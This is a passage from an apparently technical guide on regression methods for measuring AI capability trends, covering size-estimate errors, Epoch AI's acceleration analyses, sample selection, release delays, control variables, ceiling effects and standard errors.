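where u has no relation to true size, release date or anything else that affects the score. The estimated size coefficient is then the true one multiplied by

λ = V / (V + variance of u)

where V is the variance of true log size among models released at the same time. This shrinkage is called attenuation. (λ here has nothing to do with the penalty for wrong answers.)

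For a band of 3.2× either way, the variance of u is 0.31² ≈ 0.096. If true sizes have a standard deviation of 0.8 log₁₀ units, λ is 0.64/0.736, and the size coefficient shrinks to 87 percent of its true value. Frontier models alone cover a narrower range of sizes. If the standard deviation of their sizes is 0.3 units, λ is 0.09/0.186, and the coefficient shrinks to about half its true value.

Because newer models tend to be larger, part of the lost size effect passes into the time coefficient. If log size grows by p units a month, the estimated time coefficient becomes

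b₂ + b₁ · (1 − λ) · p

With 15 points per tenfold increase in size and growth of 0.057 units a month, as in Li's sample, the bias is 0.11 points a month in the wider sample and 0.44 in the narrower one. Li estimates the time trend at 0.13 points a month. The error would therefore be tolerable on a test with a steep trend but could produce most or all of a small measured trend.

These figures assume that every size is an estimate. If only some are, the average error variance is smaller, but the errors affect the frontier models that the researcher wanted to keep. A researcher who trusts the figure of 0.31 can divide the size coefficient by λ and subtract the expected bias from the time coefficient, but this correction works only if the errors are random.

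Errors in IKP estimates can also trend over time. Li's line gives 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 235 billion for Opus 4.8, all without reasoning. Refusals rose over these releases, so Li treats such estimates as lower bounds. Someone who entered them as actual sizes would record a fivefold reduction between 4.6 and 4.8. At 15 points per tenfold increase in size, the regression would predict a score 11 points lower for the newer model. If the two models scored the same, those 11 points would be counted as progress.

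### When the size comes from a benchmark score

A size inferred from IKP cannot help explain IKP scores. Suppose a closed model has 1 trillion parameters and better training raises its score 5 points above the line. Inferring its size from that score gives 2.1 trillion parameters, which puts the model on the line and hides the improvement. If every size in a regression were inferred this way, the fit would be perfect and the time coefficient would be zero, no matter how much models of a given size had improved. Li avoids this problem by using only models of known size in the trend regression.

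Using published guesses can be circular in a less obvious way. Thompson estimates model size partly from gains on MMLU-Pro, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses Thompson's figures for 16 closed models in a regression that explains MMLU-Pro scores. If Thompson assigned a larger size to a model because it did well on that test, the regression would attribute to scale some of the improvement that came from better methods. The paper also repeats the analysis without these models, which avoids the problem. Thompson now raises the confidence grade of an entry when other methods, including Li's, agree with it, so Thompson's and Li's figures are becoming less independent.

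Using model sizes inferred from one test to explain scores on another is easier to defend, but the errors may still be related. If a developer has unusually good training data, its models may score higher on both tests than other models of the same size. Their inferred sizes would then be too large, and the size coefficient would include some of the benefit of the data.

The method also assumes that factual recall at fixed size does not improve over time. If recall rises by 0.13 points a month, inferred sizes drift upward by 0.13/15.9 ≈ 0.008 log₁₀ units a month, or a factor of almost 1.6 over two years. On a test where a tenfold increase in size adds 20 points, this drift would lower the time coefficient by about 0.16 points a month. That is small compared with the rise of almost 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, but it would hide a trend as slow as the one Li found for factual recall.

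## Fitting the best models against date alone

Leaving size out of the regression lets researchers include the leading closed models without guessing their unpublished parameter counts. The usual method is to take the best models of each period, regardless of developer or size, and fit their scores to release date.

The slope of such a fit combines several kinds of change. If scores depend on size, date and reasoning mode, the omitted-variable formula gives

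date-only slope = gain at fixed size + (size effect × growth in log size) + (reasoning effect × growth in the share of reasoning models)

The slope also depends on which models developers choose to release and when. The combined slope is the right quantity for forecasting what the best model will be able to do next year, but it is much less useful for explaining why the rate has changed. With the earlier values of 0.2 points a month at fixed size and 15 points per tenfold increase in size, the date-only slope is 0.5 points a month when log₁₀ size grows by 0.02 a month. If developers scale up faster and log₁₀ size grows by 0.05 a month, the slope rises to 0.95, even though efficiency gains are no faster.

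### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than three dozen benchmarks into a single score for each model. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Another measure is the 50 percent time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to almost 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon so that a constant doubling time becomes a straight line.

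The third measure is an index of several mathematics tests. Not every model took every test, so Epoch AI estimated each model's ability θ from the formula

probability of a correct answer = σ(a · (θ − b))

where b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. Epoch AI built the fourth measure in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

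In the table of candidate curves, t is time and the other letters are constants to fit.

| Curve | Equation | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | The rate changes once, or never |
| Log-augmented | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Slow acceleration |
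| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI used expanding-window validation to compare the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors, then added one more observation to the early group and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI chose in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each window.

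The reasoning split predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

When Epoch AI checked whether removing one observation or a block of days would change which curve ranked first, several other accelerating curves often did about as well as the split. The data therefore support an acceleration but don't show whether progress has settled at a faster constant rate or is still speeding up. The early windows contained no reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, so they can't show whether a separate line for such models would have helped.

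### A jump and a change of slope

The reasoning split is a regression with an indicator and an interaction:

score = b₀ + b₁ · t + c · R + d · (R × t)

As before, R marks reasoning models and d is the difference between the two slopes. The gap between the lines at time t is c + d · t.

Epoch AI later refitted the two lines to ECI data from September 1, 2026. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. With t in years since September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the published trend lines correspond to

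ECI = 132.6 + 6.4 · t + 4.7 · R + 7.8 · (R × t)

Reasoning models therefore began 4.7 points higher, about nine months of progress at the older rate. The coefficient c depends on where t starts, and it measures this jump only if t is zero at the changeover. If t counted from January 2023, c would be −8.5, because it would describe reasoning models extrapolated back to a date when none existed.

The slope for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4. The best non-reasoning score hardly changed between GPT-4, in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. It then rose by 11 points in the 12 months to GPT-4.5. Refitting the non-reasoning line without GPT-4 raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and the reasoning line is then only 1.3 times as steep as it. Epoch AI started with GPT-4 because it considers that model the first true frontier model in the dataset. The ratio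 between the two slopes is still a rough estimate, since removing one model changes it so much.

#### One break in time

An alternative is to ignore the type of model and let the trend bend once:

score = b₀ + b₁ · t + d · max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the date of the bend, where the two segments meet, and the slope is b₁ before it and b₁ + d after it. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of τ on the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend on April 8, 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

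The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters, fell from 48.8 for a straight line to 43.6 for a line with a break. That difference favors the break by a factor of about 13. The date of the break is much less certain than the acceleration. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the middle 90 percent of break dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

Reasoning could still have caused the bend, even though the whole date range comes before the first reasoning model. The two segments have to meet, so the equation cannot represent a sudden jump. The reasoning line from the split, extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A continuous fit to data with a jump in September would therefore tend to bend too early. Non-reasoning models improved rapidly during 2024, so progress may instead have sped up before reasoning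 models appeared. Allowing both a jump and a bend at an unknown date would help to separate these explanations, but 17 models are very few for such an equation.

### Why the split does not identify a cause

Around the time developers introduced reasoning models, they let models use more computation per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning after the main training run, and trained models to write out intermediate reasoning. The indicator R represents all three changes together, so its coefficients cannot separate their contributions to the gain.

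The reasoning label also closely tracks release date. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model, and the first reasoning models date from September 2024, so the two groups overlap for less than six months. Outside that period, the slope for reasoning models also captures anything else that sped up progress, such as larger training runs or better data. The rule mislabels some models, such as GPT-4.1, but this does not affect the fitted line because none of them set a record. The mislabeling would affect a regression on all releases.

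The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth, WeirdML V2, limits attempts and tools in a way that recent training has not focused on. This pattern is consistent with reinforcement learning having caused the acceleration, but WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend could easily go undetected.

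Paired scores from the same weights would not settle the question either, because both settings share whatever the weights gained from reinforcement learning.

#### Which company holds the record

A trend through the best models can also change because a different company has taken the lead. OpenAI made 4 of the 10 models in Epoch AI's non-reasoning line and 10 of the 13 in its reasoning line. In a November 2026 post in the running series *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but only in late 2025.

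Epoch AI's scores are consistent with that account. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and by 22.4 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but its best score grew by only 8.6 points a year over the next seven months. The introduction of reasoning mode therefore coincided with a jump in Anthropic's best score but no immediate change in slope. That would make sense if the slope depends on the scale of reinforcement learning, which can grow long after a company releases its first reasoning model.

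The endpoint matters here too. The recent rate is 22.4 points a year if the calculation ends with Fable 5, but 16.4 if it ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the same period using internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analysis choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI systems helping with research account for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. nostalgebraist suggests instead that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Both explanations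 predict a steeper line after late 2025, so scores and dates alone cannot distinguish them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Model size is another possible confounder. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the unusually large jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to leaked information, belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If the leak is accurate, the jump partly reflects a one-time increase in scale, and progress may slow once training compute returns to its earlier trend.

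### How the choice of releases shapes the line

Epoch AI's standard sample contains only models that beat every earlier score, so it selects on the outcome. A model with a lucky score is more likely to enter, and a later model of equal ability is likely to be left out. GPT-5 Pro set a record by 0.3 points, although the 90 percent interval for its score is more than 3 points wide.

Keeping only record-setters also removes evidence of a slowdown. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in the data beat it before September 1. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6. The reasoning line had reached 165 by late August, but this shortfall did not affect the fit because a period without a record adds no observations.

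The next record, a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed the gap (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The line projects 165.3 for September 3, the day Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). One score near the line is weak support for a constant rate, because the 90 percent prediction interval runs from 162 to 171, a range equivalent to more than seven months of progress.

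Frequent releases cause two other problems. In a regression with one row per release, a six-month period with many releases counts for more than one with few. Release frequency also affects how far the best public model lags behind what developers could publish. Suppose that developers' best models improve by a steady 6 points a year. On average, the public model is six months out of date with one release a year, and six weeks out of date with a release every three months. Switching from yearly to quarterly releases therefore adds four and a half months of apparent progress, or about 2.3 points, even though development has not sped up.

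To check whether such choices mattered, Epoch AI prepared four versions of each dataset:

- The record-only version has one row for each model that set a record.
- The daily-maximum version has one row for each day, with the best score so far.
- The daily-interpolated version draws a straight line between successive records and takes a value from it for each day.
- The named-release version keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leaves out minor variants.

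If the best score is 50 in January and 56 the next January, the daily maximum in the July between them is 50, while the interpolated value is 53. Interpolation gives every month equal weight and removes the artificial steps, but it still uses only record scores. It also produces hundreds of daily values from a dozen or so models, so treating those days as independent would make the standard error far too small. This is why Epoch AI removed whole blocks of days in its stability check.

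Sampling by named release largely avoids selecting models by score, since a disappointing numbered model stays in the sample. Some selection remains, because a company can see a model's results before deciding whether to release it and whether to give it a new number or a minor label. The sample also omits developers such as DeepSeek and xAI. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions, so neither selecting only record-setting models nor release frequency is likely to explain the whole acceleration.

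Recorded dates can also be wrong. In the data used to find the April 2024 break, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a score of 132.3 and a date of May 24, 2024. Epoch AI's later data list two versions of the model, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7, so the earlier entry evidently combines the September score with a May date. Correcting this entry removes Gemini from the list of record-setting models and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best-fitting break then moves about five weeks later, to mid-May, and the slope after the break rises from 15.5 to about 16 points a year.

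### The delay between training and release

None of the four versions corrects for the time between the end of training and public release. A constant delay would do no harm, since it moves every model by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. A changing delay does bias the slope:

measured slope = true slope × (time between training dates / time between release dates)

Suppose a developer finishes two models 29 months apart, and releases the first seven months after finishing it and the second two months after finishing it. The releases are then 24 months apart, so progress looks 29/24 ≈ 1.2 times as fast as it was.

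Evidence on actual delays is patchy. In an analysis of how long developers use each type of chip, Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 around August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. METR (2026) reports having access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days during a pre-release evaluation, which implies a delay of at least two weeks but gives no upper limit.

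GPT-4's delay matters because the model strongly influences the non-reasoning line. Dating it seven months earlier while leaving the other nine models in place would lower the slope from 6.4 to 4.6 points a year. The other models had delays too, so 4.6 is not a corrected estimate, but it shows how much differences in delay could change the slope.

Including unreleased models brings the data closer to the actual pace of development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raise an earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, but that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope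 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well.

Mixing internal and public models can introduce a new bias if the two groups are dated by different events. Suppose a researcher dates public models by release and internal ones by when staff could first use them, two months before release. At 14 points a year, each internal model would sit 2.3 points above a trend based on release dates. If all the internal models are recent, the end of the line will look steeper even when progress is constant. To avoid this, the researcher needs the date of first internal use for the older models too, but developers rarely publish it.

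## Choosing controls, indicators and error estimates

As Zhu (2026) writes in *One Capability or Many?*, release date in a regression "stands in for everything that arrives with newer models", including better data, new architectures and bigger budgets. Researchers have to decide which of these changes count as progress before they choose controls, because the same variable can be a confounder for one question and a mediator for another.

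Whether a regression on active parameters should include an indicator for MoE design depends on the question. Later models score higher at a given active size through two causal paths. The first is that developers have learned more about building MoE models and so build more of them, and the second is that data and training methods have improved. If the question is how much more capability developers now get from each active parameter by any means, both paths count. MoE design is then a mediator, and including the indicator removes part of the effect being estimated. If the question is how much data and training have improved apart from architecture, only the second path counts, and the regression should include the indicator.

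Suppose MoE design adds 10 points at a given active size, the share of MoE models grows by 2 percentage points a month, and everything else adds 0.1 points a month. The time coefficient is then 0.1 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.3 without an MoE indicator and 0.1 with one. The difference of 0.2 is bias for someone studying training methods, but real progress for someone studying active parameters. Similarly, Li's trend of 0.84 points a month at fixed active size is an artifact if the question is how much a weight can store, but a reasonable estimate of how much recall has improved for the money if a company pays mainly for computation per token.

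Reasoning mode lies on a similar causal path, since later models are more likely to have been trained to reason, which raises their scores. Researchers studying what users get from new models should count that gain, but those studying how much ability fits into a set of weights, or can be achieved with a fixed amount of computation, should control for reasoning mode. Evaluators also influence the mode. If they test new models at maximum effort and old ones at a lower setting than those models offered, the resulting gain isn't progress under any definition. Even researchers who count reasoning as progress therefore need a fixed rule for choosing settings.

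### Controls that introduce bias

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) gives the general rule for estimating a total effect. A set of controls is admissible if it blocks every non-causal path between cause and outcome and excludes variables on the causal path and anything they influence. The paper applies this rule to multiverse analysis, in which researchers refit a regression with many combinations of controls and look at the spread of results. It objects that changing the controls can change which effect the regression estimates. Li's time coefficients of 0.131 without the reasoning indicator and 0.075 with it differ in this way. Only the larger figure includes gains that came through reasoning mode, so the average of the two would estimate neither effect.

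The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a simpler rule of thumb, which is to avoid controlling for anything determined after the cause. If release date is treated as the cause, the rule taken literally would exclude size, architecture and reasoning mode as controls, leaving only a regression on date alone. Researchers who hold size fixed break the rule on purpose, to estimate the part of the trend that does not come from growth in size.

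Breaking the rule can introduce bias, because a developer's resources also affect model size. A variable with two causes is called a collider, and holding it fixed can create a correlation between otherwise unrelated causes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two independent diseases, either of which can put someone in the hospital. Among hospital patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other. Similarly, only a well-funded developer could train a 100-billion-parameter model in 2023, but a much smaller team could in 2026. Comparing models of that size therefore tends to compare strong early developers with weaker recent ones.

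This bias depends on how strongly developers' resources affect model size and capability. Suppose log₁₀ size grows by 0.05 a month, and a developer one standard deviation richer than average trains models 0.5 log₁₀ units larger. Other influences on size have a standard deviation of 0.5 log₁₀ units. If richer developers also have better data, which adds 2 points per standard deviation of resources, the time coefficient will be 0.1 points a month too low and the size coefficient will be 2 points per tenfold increase in size too high. Whitfill describes this kind of selection bias. Developer effects remove only the part caused by lasting differences between developers.

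Researchers often need fewer controls than the list of possible confounders suggests, because one variable can block several confounding paths. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) makes this point with causal diagrams. On Li's recall test, for example, an MoE indicator adds almost nothing to a regression that already includes total parameters.

### Overlap between old and new models

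In the four-model example, both models from 2024 are dense and both from 2026 are MoE. A regression on active size can therefore establish only the sum of the two effects:

24 × time coefficient + MoE coefficient = 15

Collecting thousands more models with the same pattern would not separate the effect of release date from that of the indicator. Statistical programs often drop one of the two variables, so the output may show a precise trend of 0.625 points a month only because the program dropped the indicator.

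To separate the effects, researchers need dense and MoE models from the same period, preferably of similar size. A single dense model from 2026 would make the equation solvable, but the whole trend would then depend on that model's score. A 3-point error in the score would change the time coefficient by 3/24 = 0.125 points a month, almost as much as Li's entire estimate.

Li's sample includes early MoE models, such as Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, and recent dense ones, such as Qwen3.5-27B, so the two types overlap in release date. They overlap less in size. No model that Li labels as MoE has fewer than 26 billion parameters. Above 125 billion, the only dense models are two 405-billion-parameter versions of Hermes, and both left more than 80 percent of the fifth-tier questions unanswered. The comparison between dense and MoE models therefore relies mainly on models between 26 and 125 billion parameters,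 and the regression assumes that the gap between the two types is the same outside that range.

The variance inflation factor (VIF), which extends the earlier collinearity formula from two predictors to any number, measures a less extreme lack of overlap:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²_date)

Here R²_date is the R² from regressing release date on all the other predictors. Correlation between release date and those predictors multiplies the standard error of the time coefficient by the square root of the VIF, which is infinite in the four-model example.

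Adding both indicators to Li's regression raises the standard error of the time coefficient only from 0.099 to 0.107. This implies that the VIF rises from about 1.3 to 1.5, so size, reasoning mode and architecture together explain about a third of the variation in release dates. Collinearity is therefore a minor problem in Li's data. The VIF can be low even when one size range has almost no dense models, so researchers should also count the models in each combination of year, size range and architecture.

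### Indicators, interactions and group effects

A property like reasoning mode can enter the regression in several ways.

| Term | Assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The same gap in points at every size and date | Models with and without the property at similar sizes and dates |
| Interaction with date | A separate straight trend for each type of model | A wide range of dates within each type |
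| Continuous measure | Equal steps on the chosen scale have equal effects | A recorded value for every model |
| Fixed effects | Differences between groups stay constant over time | Groups with releases on several dates |
| Random effects | Differences between groups are unrelated to size and date | Enough groups to estimate how much they vary |

Developer fixed effects can leave much less data for estimating the time coefficient. Eight of the 23 developers in Li's sample have only one model each, and those eight models contribute nothing to that estimate when fixed effects are included. Random effects would let these models contribute and would require estimating one variance instead of 22 developer coefficients, but they require the stronger assumption in the table.

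Small samples limit every option. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses size and architecture to predict results for only 19 open models. With n models, k predictors unrelated to the score still produce an average R² of k/(n − 1). For 19 models, two such predictors would explain 11 percent of the variation in scores on average, and six would explain 33 percent.

#### A mixed model with several reasoning levels

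Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, provides a useful example of a more detailed specification. Its outcome is not a capability score. Kauk asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, testing each model at every reasoning setting it offers. This gave 649 combinations of model and setting. A version of the equation is

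log-odds of average answer = fixed terms + developer effect + model effect

The fixed terms include release date, price and six indicators for reasoning level. There are seven levels, from none to maximum, and medium is the baseline. The two group effects, model and developer, are random. The model effect accounts for answers from the same model at different settings, and the developer effect accounts for similarities among one developer's models.

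Six indicators let each level have its own effect, but some are estimated from little data, since only 20 combinations use the "minimal" level. Kauk also tried numbering the levels from 0 to 6 and fitting one coefficient, which assumes every step has the same effect. Likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether the more flexible equation fits better than chance would explain, showed no clear departure from equal steps for the models' estimates (p = 0.18) or the upper limits of their ranges (p = 0.82), but did show one for the lower limits (p = 0.017). A third version replaced the levels with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, which is usually the better control for capability scores too.

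In the version with numbered levels, Kauk split each model's level into the model's average and the deviation from it. The coefficient on the deviations compares settings of the same model, while the coefficient on the averages compares different models and so can also reflect whatever else distinguishes models with high-effort settings. A capability regression could use the same split to keep those differences out of the estimated gain from reasoning. The 73 of Kauk's 241 models that were tested at only one level provide no information about the gain within a model.

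### Scores near the floor and ceiling

Fitting a straight line to raw scores assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale, which is false near the limits of a test. Suppose models of a fixed size start at 73 percent and improve by exactly 1 unit of log-odds a year. Their scores would rise to 88, 95 and 98 percent over the next three years. The yearly gains shrink from 15 points to 3, so a regression on raw scores would show a slowdown caused entirely by the ceiling. Large models also reach the ceiling first, which can create a false interaction between size and date.

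Converting scores to log-odds removes this distortion if progress really is steady on that scale. On multiple-choice tests, researchers should first correct for guessing:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum score − guessing rate)

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a raw score of 40 percent becomes (40 − 25)/75 = 20 percent when corrected for guessing. Epoch AI uses this formula for WeirdML V2, but sets the maximum below 100 percent for some questions and changes negative results to zero.

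Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0 or 100 percent and very noisy near those scores. On a 200-question test, the sampling error in log-odds is about 0.14 for a model that scores 50 percent and 0.5 for one that scores 98 percent. Dropping models at or below chance would bias the sample, and replacing their zeros with a small number makes the result depend on the number chosen. A better approach, where the counts are available, is to model the number of correct answers directly, with a random effect for each model to allow for extra variation.

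The S-shaped curve need not be symmetric either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tried curves that approach the floor and ceiling at different rates and got similar results on MMLU-Pro. Raw scores are a reasonable choice for Li's test because its seven tiers cover a wide range of difficulty. Each tier has its own S-shaped curve, and the average of seven staggered curves is close to a straight line. The open models score between 11 and 77 percent, well away from both limits.

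### Choosing a level for the standard errors

Clustering by base weights accounts only for errors shared by variants of the same model. Clustering by developer also covers errors from reused data and training methods, but it leaves fewer independent groups. Five developers supply 58 of Li's 100 rows, with Alibaba alone supplying 17. Li's 23 developers amount to about 11 effective clusters under a common formula, which divides the square of the total number of rows by the sum of the squared group sizes.

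Standard errors based on so few clusters are uncertain and tend to be too small. One adjustment is to use a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus one. With ten developers, a 95 percent interval then extends 2.26 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. Researchers can also bootstrap whole clusters. To estimate how consistent answers were across repeated runs, Kauk resampled models and kept all the settings of each, whereas Li resampled individual rows. In a trend regression, a second interval clustered by developer shows whether dependence beyond shared weights matters.

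Changing the unit of analysis can also change the estimate itself. Zhu studied how much of the variation shared by twelve benchmarks a single underlying factor explains. Among 96 configurations, each a base model at one reasoning setting, removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. With one row for each of 89 base models, the share fell by 24.1 points, which met the threshold. The 95 percent interval for the 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so neither the failure nor the pass is secure.

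### Comparing specifications

Unlike nested tests, information criteria can also compare two equations when neither is a special case of the other. The two most common are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted coefficients, n the number of rows and L the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted equation. Lower values are better. BIC penalizes extra terms more heavily once there are at least eight rows.

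For linear regressions on the same n scores, adding terms changes −2 ln L by n times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old unexplained variation. In Li's data, adding date and reasoning mode to size changes it by 100 × ln(0.1763/0.1852) ≈ −4.9. The two extra coefficients add 4 to the AIC and 9.2 to the BIC, so AIC is lower by 0.9 for the larger equation, while BIC is lower by 4.3 for size alone. A researcher who followed BIC would drop release date, the variable the study is about. A small time coefficient is itself a finding about progress, so it does not justify removing the variable. Both criteria also treat the rows as independent, and neither can directly compare a fit to raw scores with a fit to log-odds.

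Validation on new data is a tougher test of prediction, provided the new data are independent of the data used for fitting. In Li's leave-one-out check, removing DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves its reasoning variant in the sample. This probably matters little for a straight line fitted to 93 models, but it could make an equation with family effects seem to predict much better than it does. Holding out whole families prevents this problem. Holding out later dates, as Epoch AI does with its expanding windows, tests whether a trend continues.

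A small trend is hard to detect with either kind of validation. Li's coefficient of 0.13 changes predictions a year ahead by 1.6 points, while individual models' scores typically fall 5 to 7 points from the fitted line. The Densing benchmark of 1.29 implies a further gain of 14 points over the same year, which could be checked quickly against later models.

#### What a high R² leaves open

A regression with a biased coefficient can still predict scores very well. Suppose scores depend only on size and training tokens, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 8 points. If every developer increases tokens tenfold every 20 months, a regression on size and release date will fit perfectly, because date tracks the missing token count. It will also show a gain of 0.4 points a month at fixed size, even though training methods have not improved.

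R² also depends on the range of model sizes in the sample. With a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in size and a scatter of 5 points around the line, R² is 0.90 if the standard deviation of log₁₀ size is 1, and 0.69 if it is 0.5. Similarly, R² in Li's results is 0.875 for dense models and 0.667 for MoE models, which cover a narrower range, although the slopes are nearly equal at 15.1 and 14.5 points.

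A regression with a low R² can still estimate a coefficient correctly. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open models could keep track of a character's mistaken beliefs. Parameters, training tokens and instruction tuning explained 44 percent of the variation in accuracy. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 8 points, with a standard error of 2. That estimate could be biased if large and small models also differ in ways the regression leaves out, such as release date.

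### Specifications for four questions

The table gives a starting point for four common questions. The regressions for active parameters and training efficiency have no MoE term because sparsity is part of the progress being measured. A researcher who wants to measure progress apart from architecture should add log(total/active) to either regression, as long as the sample has enough overlap.

| Question | Size measure | Controls besides date | Sample | Error estimate |
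|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much knowledge does each parameter store? | Log total parameters, including lookup tables | Reasoning mode; the same instruction to guess for every model | Open-weight models of all sizes, dense and MoE | Clustered by base weights, then by developer |
| How much capability does each active parameter provide? | Log active parameters | Log tokens per answer, or a reasoning indicator | Open-weight models with known active counts, tested under the same conditions | Clustered by base weights, then by developer |
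| How efficiently do developers use training compute? | Log training compute, from active parameters and tokens | Results with and without developer effects | Separately trained base models; distilled models only in a separate fit | Clustered by developer, adjusted for few clusters |
| How fast is the frontier moving? | None | None for size, architecture or reasoning | Leading open and closed models, chosen and tested by a fixed rule | Resampling of blocks of time, plus forecast errors on later models |
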